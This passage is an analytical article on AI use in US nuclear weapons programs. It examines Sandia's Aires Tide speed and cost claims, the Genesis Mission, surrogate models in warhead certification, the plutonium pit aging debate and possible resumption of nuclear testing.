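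The smaller size also affects the vibration data. Halving every dimension of a structure while keeping the same materials doubles its natural frequencies. Engineers can correct for this, but the correction relies on the kind of model that a full-size flight would test.

Sandia still uses rockets to collect re-entry data. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes Atrax, a flight that measured vibration during a real re-entry for the W93, a new warhead for submarines. Ross Wagnild, an aerospace engineer at the laboratory, said Atrax was improving confidence in the simulations used to design the W93's parts. Aires Tide could do the same job only if a full-size vehicle survived a comparable flight.

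### How much faster and cheaper

Sandia says its researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and that this would normally take about two years. Those figures make Aires Tide about 4.8 times faster than usual. NNSA says it was seven times faster than "traditional manufacturing", but doesn't describe that baseline further. If the project took five months, NNSA's figure implies a normal time of 35 months, nearly a year longer than Sandia's estimate. NNSA may have compared it with a different earlier project or timed only part of the work.

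The five months also ended before the drop tests. More than seven months passed between October and 19 May, so if the usual two years includes a flight test, the project was only a little over three times faster than usual.

Sandia and NNSA both say the project was 15 times cheaper, but they seem to be measuring different things. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, applied the figure to "producing these vehicles", while NNSA applied it to the product's development. A production cost could leave out the engineers' salaries, the computing time and the AI license, which a development cost should include. Turner said the team has data for cost and time comparisons, but neither Sandia nor NNSA gives a dollar figure for Aires Tide or for the vehicle they compare it with.

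Printing could account for much of the roughly 19 months that Aires Tide saved against Sandia's two-year baseline. Sandia's slides introducing CAMINO, its new manufacturing center in New Mexico, list typical waits of four months for simple machining, six months for specialty machining and up to a year for large castings and forgings. Replacing a four-month wait with a week of printing would explain about a fifth of the time saved, and replacing a year's wait would explain about three-fifths. These estimates are rough, because Sandia hasn't said which of these waits the older method involved or whether other work went on during them.

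The AI's savings are harder to estimate. Turner said engineers would otherwise have to create and evaluate each design by hand, but he didn't say how many designs or hours that would involve. By 2022, engineers elsewhere were combining automated design software with 3D printing to develop spacecraft structures much faster, so some of the gain may have been possible without a frontier language model. If Frincke's cost figure covers production alone, printing probably explains most of it, since the AI was used mainly for design.

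To separate the two effects, a second team would need to design the same vehicle without the AI and make it on the same printer. That team would also need the same freedom from production requirements, since a demonstrator can probably skip much of the checking and paperwork that a weapon component needs. Organization mattered too. Turner said getting all the sites to share design files was one of the difficulties, and a team that had solved this would work faster with or without AI.

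### The Genesis Mission

NNSA presents Aires Tide as the "first tangible demonstration" of the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy program to link national laboratory supercomputers and AI tools. But work on Aires Tide began in October 2025, before President Trump ordered Genesis on 24 November and the department formally announced it on 5 December. El Capitan and Venado were also already running by then. The laboratories may have started the project in anticipation of Genesis, or NNSA may have adopted a project already under way. Turner does credit Genesis with connecting the computers, AI models and engineers.

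The department's Office of Science leads Genesis in partnership with NNSA. Brian Spears, the Livermore physicist behind the ignition forecast, is Genesis's technical director, and Sandia's Siva Rajamanickam and Dana Grisham are on the leadership team for infrastructure and data, according to LLNL (2026). Much of the program is open science. Livermore leads ten of its first-phase projects, in fields including fusion, biology and quantum technology, and contributes to 19 others.

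Williams described the weapons side in a 2026 speech, *NNSA Administrator Brandon Williams Remarks at SW21*, saying NNSA would spend $600 million on AI that year. The agency had hired Amazon in January to connect its cloud and AI software to the supercomputers at the weapons laboratories. NNSA later authorized its first cloud system for secret and restricted data, and FedScoop reports that the system will support Genesis. Williams expects the program to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production.

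He also said that "all NNSA AI efforts will move through Genesis". Under that policy, NNSA can credit Genesis with any AI result its laboratories produce, regardless of how much the program contributed. The think tank IFP notes that Genesis is supposed to double the productivity and influence of US research in ten years, and urges the department to choose challenges with measurable outcomes. For Aires Tide, that would mean publishing the costs and schedules behind the comparison.

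Los Alamos has proposed using AI for much more than designing a test vehicle. In *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), the laboratory says that with sustained investment it could build frontier-class models from its experimental data, including records of weapons tests, and speed up every phase of weapons design, experiment and production.

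## What is claimed about certifying aging warheads

The Los Alamos proposal is one of many official claims about AI and the stockpile. In increasing order of ambition, officials and laboratories claim that AI speeds up analysis, helps find defects and forecast aging, shortens certification, and lets the United States field new weapons quickly. The public evidence is strongest for the claim that AI speeds up analysis. The certification claim is harder to support because a faster prediction is not necessarily more accurate, and a laboratory has to show how far its prediction might be wrong.

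### Speed, defects and aging

The fullest public plan is *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), written by staff from all three laboratories and NNSA. It reports that surrogate models have run up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation, "with only limited degradation in accuracy", but does not identify the problems simulated or quantify the lost accuracy.

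A more concrete example comes from Livermore's Vidya project, which has coordinated much of the laboratory's machine learning for weapons simulation since 2019. Many simulations track a material with a mesh that moves with it. Where the material swirls, the mesh can tangle and turn inside out. Designers prevent this with a "relaxer", software that lets the mesh move differently from the material, but too much relaxation blurs physical detail. Finding the right settings can take several restarts. Livermore describes a neural network that learns over repeated runs where tangling is likely and relaxes the mesh only there. The simulation still calculates the physics, and designers can check the result against a run that an expert tuned by hand. Livermore gives no figure for the time saved.

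Vidya's longer-term aim is a virtual design assistant that would let one expert do more of the workflow, with more automation by 2030. Brad Wallin, who runs Livermore's weapons program, told SIGNAL Media that he wants AI to speed up the search for new materials, design work, and data exchange between designers and factories, but he made no claim about certification.

Ahrens and colleagues propose software that would screen parts for flaws in real time, which they compare to AI-assisted medical imaging. They also propose training language models on classified weapons documents to help trace a defect to its cause. For aging, they propose "digital twins", computer models of particular weapons or parts that engineers keep matched to inspection data. Most of this is about what AI could do. The Department of Energy's *AI*, an undated web page, says digital twins are already used to predict aging,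 but gives no example. Sandia's work on CT scans makes the claim about defects plausible. Supporting the claim about aging would require comparing a forecast with a later inspection, and neither the strategy nor the department's page reports such a comparison.

### Certification and new weapons

Livermore opens its account of Vidya by calling AI and machine learning "essential components" in supporting the assessment and certification of the stockpile without underground tests. The examples that follow are the mesh relaxer, fusion target design and various data tools. All of these could help someone prepare a certification, but none shows that a warhead meets its requirements.

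Ahrens and colleagues expect automated screening to relieve bottlenecks in certifying materials and parts, which is a narrower task than certifying a warhead. The Department of Energy goes further and writes that AI-enhanced manufacturing and certification may "drastically reduce the time to field a new weapon system". It doesn't give the current timeline, a target or a method.

David Beck, nominated in 2025 to run NNSA's weapons programs, wrote in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for David Beck* that AI would become "an indispensable tool", and named materials, design and manufacturing as uses. He mentioned certification only when discussing advanced simulation and computing in general. Asked whether NNSA was developing AI effectively compared with US adversaries, he replied that he was "not privy" to its activities. The Washington Times (2025), covering his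 testimony, reported that he had disclosed the use of AI to maintain and modernize all current warheads, but his written answers support only the vaguer statement that NNSA was already using AI in its missions.

Brandon Williams, NNSA's administrator, made the most ambitious claim in September 2026, when he argued that the ability to "quickly field bespoke nuclear weapons" would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with novel weapons of their own. He expects this speed to depend largely on new technologies, above all AI, and offers Aires Tide as the proof of concept. But Aires Tide is a test vehicle, so its makers never had to certify a nuclear explosive. Sandia National Laboratories' *Rapid Capabilities* describes an NNSA team that aims to cut the time for fielding a new weapon from ten years to between three and five. The team has not yet shown that AI can make this possible.

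### The strategy's own limits

Ahrens and colleagues write that machine learning is hard to apply to weapons work because a good model may need tens of thousands to millions of training examples, while the laboratories have "relatively few full-scale experiments" and limited data from nuclear tests. The laboratories also often make small numbers of unique parts, and the failure of a single one can be catastrophic. The strategy therefore calls for simulated data to fill the gaps and for networks with known physical laws built in.

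It also requires that, until researchers resolve problems of trust such as bias and the difficulty of explaining a model's answer, the laboratories either restrict AI in high-consequence decisions to validated solutions or keep a person in the workflow. The second option weakens the rule, because a person can approve an answer that nobody has validated. Review is most useful when the reviewer can check the answer against something independent. For a surrogate, that could be a run of the full simulation with the same inputs, but checking the simulation itself takes an experiment.

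NNSA does not appear to have published a later strategy that removes this condition. Congress has since legislated on the agency's AI research, but *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, describes rules about which programs NNSA may support and who pays for them. Williams says AI can support but "never replace" human expertise and accountability, which is consistent with the part of the condition about human review.

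JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, studied AI in 2023, and the strategy acknowledges comments from members of JASON's committee. The study does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether JASON accepted the thousandfold speedup or thought the condition was strict enough.

### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories express confidence in a warhead using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The margin, *M*, is the difference between expected performance and the minimum acceptable performance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that this margin matters in a thermonuclear weapon because the second stage fails completely if the first stage, the primary, releases too little energy. The uncertainty, *U*, is how far off the estimate of *M* may be.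 Confidence depends on the ratio *M*/*U*, which is 1 when the uncertainty is as large as the margin.

Real values are classified, but invented ones show how the method works. Suppose *M* = 10 and *U* = 4, so the ratio is 2.5. A team then replaces its simulation with a surrogate that adds an error of 3. If that error is independent of the others, the two combine as

*U* = √(4² + 3²) = 5,

and the ratio falls to 2. If the surrogate tends to go wrong in the same direction and the same conditions as the simulation, the errors may simply add up. Then *U* = 7 and the ratio is about 1.4.

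This loss shortens the warhead's estimated lifetime. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines the lifetime of a plutonium core as the point at which aging causes an unacceptable loss of margin. Suppose that aging removes 0.05 units of margin a year and that the laboratory wants a ratio of margin to *U* of at least 2. With *U* = 4, the margin can fall from 10 to 8, which takes 40 years. With *U* = 5, the same warhead is at its limit today, and the difference comes only from the tool used to study it.

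A surrogate can also raise the ratio by helping a team rule out inputs that conflict with experiments. If this reduced the original uncertainty from 4 to 3, and the surrogate added an error of only 1, *U* would be about 3.2 and the ratio would rise from 2.5 to about 3.2. This is the most plausible way for AI to help with certification. To show that it works, a laboratory would have to compare the total uncertainty with and without the surrogate, not just report a speedup.

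Missing physics is a worse problem than surrogate error. For example, if a simulation treats old plutonium as new when aging has removed 4 units of margin, it still gives a margin of 10, although the true margin is 6. A surrogate trained on that simulation also gives 10, however many runs it learns from. With *U* = 4, the true ratio is 1.5. Cutting the surrogate's error from 3 to 0.3 brings the calculated ratio back to almost 2.5 without changing the true ratio. Careful analysts include in *U* an allowance for physics they may have missed, but without experiments the size of that allowance is a matter of judgment. In this example, the remedy is to measure old plutonium.

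### From fusion to warheads

Livermore's fusion team already uses measurements from real shots to correct its simulations, so the ignition forecast is the obvious precedent for using machine learning on warheads.

The fusion work is a weaker precedent than it appears, because its credibility depends on testing predictions against new shots. If the team blames the capsule for an error in the code, a later shot may expose the mistake. No one can check a forecast of a warhead's full performance this way, so a similar mistake could go undetected for decades, even if the model fits all the existing data.

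Old nuclear tests offer a partial substitute. A laboratory could train a model on some of them and see how well it predicts the rest. This would be worth doing, but the trial wouldn't be truly blind, because the laboratories have long compared their codes with the same archive. A test kept from the neural network may already have shaped the simulations it learns from. The archive also contains little information about aging. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) puts the age of the plutonium cores in today's stockpile at roughly 37 to 48 years. They were about 3 to 14 years old when testing stopped in 1992.

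A defender of the laboratories can fairly reply that engineers can learn about most of a warhead without exploding it. They can test its parts, materials and subsystems and use the results to correct their models. Sandia's Atrax flight for the W93, for example, sent a re-entry vehicle up from Kauai on a three-stage sounding rocket to measure vibration that is hard to reproduce on the ground.

Sandia National Laboratories says most flights of this kind carry only internal vibration sensors, but Atrax also measured the air loads on the outside of the vehicle. If a model predicts the vibration badly, engineers can use those measurements to tell whether it got the air loads wrong or the structure's response to them. The flight took place about 18 months after Sandia received funding for it, a quick schedule made possible partly because the vehicle didn't have to match the final weapon. That was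 some two years before the W93's first scheduled flight test, early enough to change the design. Sandia does not mention AI in its account, but engineers could test a surrogate model of re-entry vibration against the same data.

This reply works well for the non-nuclear parts but only partly for the nuclear explosive package. Laboratories can measure how old plutonium behaves under pressure, and subcritical experiments can test some of the pieces together. JASON wants NNSA to speed up Scorpius, a machine that will take X-ray images of plutonium during such experiments. It asks for the experiments to begin before fiscal 2030 if possible, and by fiscal 2035 at the latest. Even with those experiments, scientists would have to calculate how the pieces behave together in a full nuclear explosion.

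### The dispute over aging plutonium

Forecasts of aging also matter for an expensive political decision. A warhead's plutonium core, called a pit, sits in the primary, where conventional explosives compress it to start the chain reaction. Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium, though some of the damage repairs itself. Before 2010, scientists tested plutonium as old as the stockpile's and saw no decline in the properties that matter for performance. They have since observed some aging effects, and in 2021 NNSA began a ten-year research plan. GAO, Congress's watchdog, says in *Nuclear Weapons* that the research will help NNSA predict how long pits will last in each type of weapon.

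JASON has reviewed plutonium aging three times. In 2006 it concluded that most types of primary would last at least 100 years (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*). In 2019 it called for the United States to re-establish pit production "expeditiously". Its latest study, finished in March 2026, found that plutonium in the stockpile is aging slowly and that the observed changes "do not call into question present weapons performance". NNSA has withheld the full report but released a three-page summary in August, which gives no new lifetime in years. JASON expects updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal 2030.

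NNSA is meanwhile rebuilding its ability to make pits. It plans to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 a year at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. Congress has required a capacity of 80 a year. NNSA's placeholder estimate for the Savannah River plant is $25 billion, and it expects to finish the plant between late 2031 and mid-2035.

Critics say NNSA has used aging to justify a program with another purpose. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), Dylan Spaulding, a scientist at the group, says the new pits are for new warheads and will make the world less stable. He and Asplund add that hurried production endangers workers and nearby communities. They also argue that the United States can maintain its land-based missiles without new warheads, unless it wants to load more warheads onto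 each missile.

Beck's written answers to the Senate support part of this. They say that two new warheads, the W87-1 and the W93, set "the pace and quantity" of the effort to restore pit production. But NNSA can also cite JASON, which still recommends a production capability in case aging causes trouble later. Because a plant takes many years to build, construction would have to start before the trouble appears. Wallin says more generally that after the Cold War the United States invested in scientific tools and much less in factories, and is now catching up on production.

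On present evidence, the critics are right that aging does not require the rapid replacement of today's pits. How fast plutonium is aging now has no bearing on whether to keep a factory as insurance or whether the new warheads are worth having.

A machine-learned forecast could still change the argument if it gave pits a shorter or longer life than the physics alone supports. JASON warns that some statistical studies are "multivariate, difficult, and risky", especially when they use historical data from experiments not designed to isolate a particular effect. It wants rigorous outside review before such analyses inform major decisions. The warning would apply to a model trained on old nuclear test data to predict aging, though JASON doesn't mention machine learning.

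### Whether nuclear tests will resume

New nuclear tests could supply some of the missing data, and the Trump administration has left that possibility open. Three days after the president said in October 2025 that testing would resume, Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the planned tests as "non-critical explosions" (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*, 2025). In February 2026 a State Department official said the United States was ready to match low-yield tests that it accuses China and Russia of conducting in secret (Tandon, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). In March another official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing program would look like, and he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions (Landay and Lewis, *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground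 nuclear weapons tests*, 2026).

The administration does not appear to have announced a decision since. NNSA set off an underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of other countries' low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

The people responsible for the stockpile aren't asking for nuclear tests either. Beck told senators in October 2025 that there was no current technical need for them, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rosen grills NNSA defense programs nominee on nuclear weapons testing* (2025). Jill Hruby, who formerly led both Sandia and NNSA, says low-yield tests would provide additional information but that stewardship doesn't need them, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). Low-yield tests also wouldn't measure a warhead's full yield, so they couldn't be used to check a forecast of it the way a NIF shot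 can be used to check a fusion forecast.
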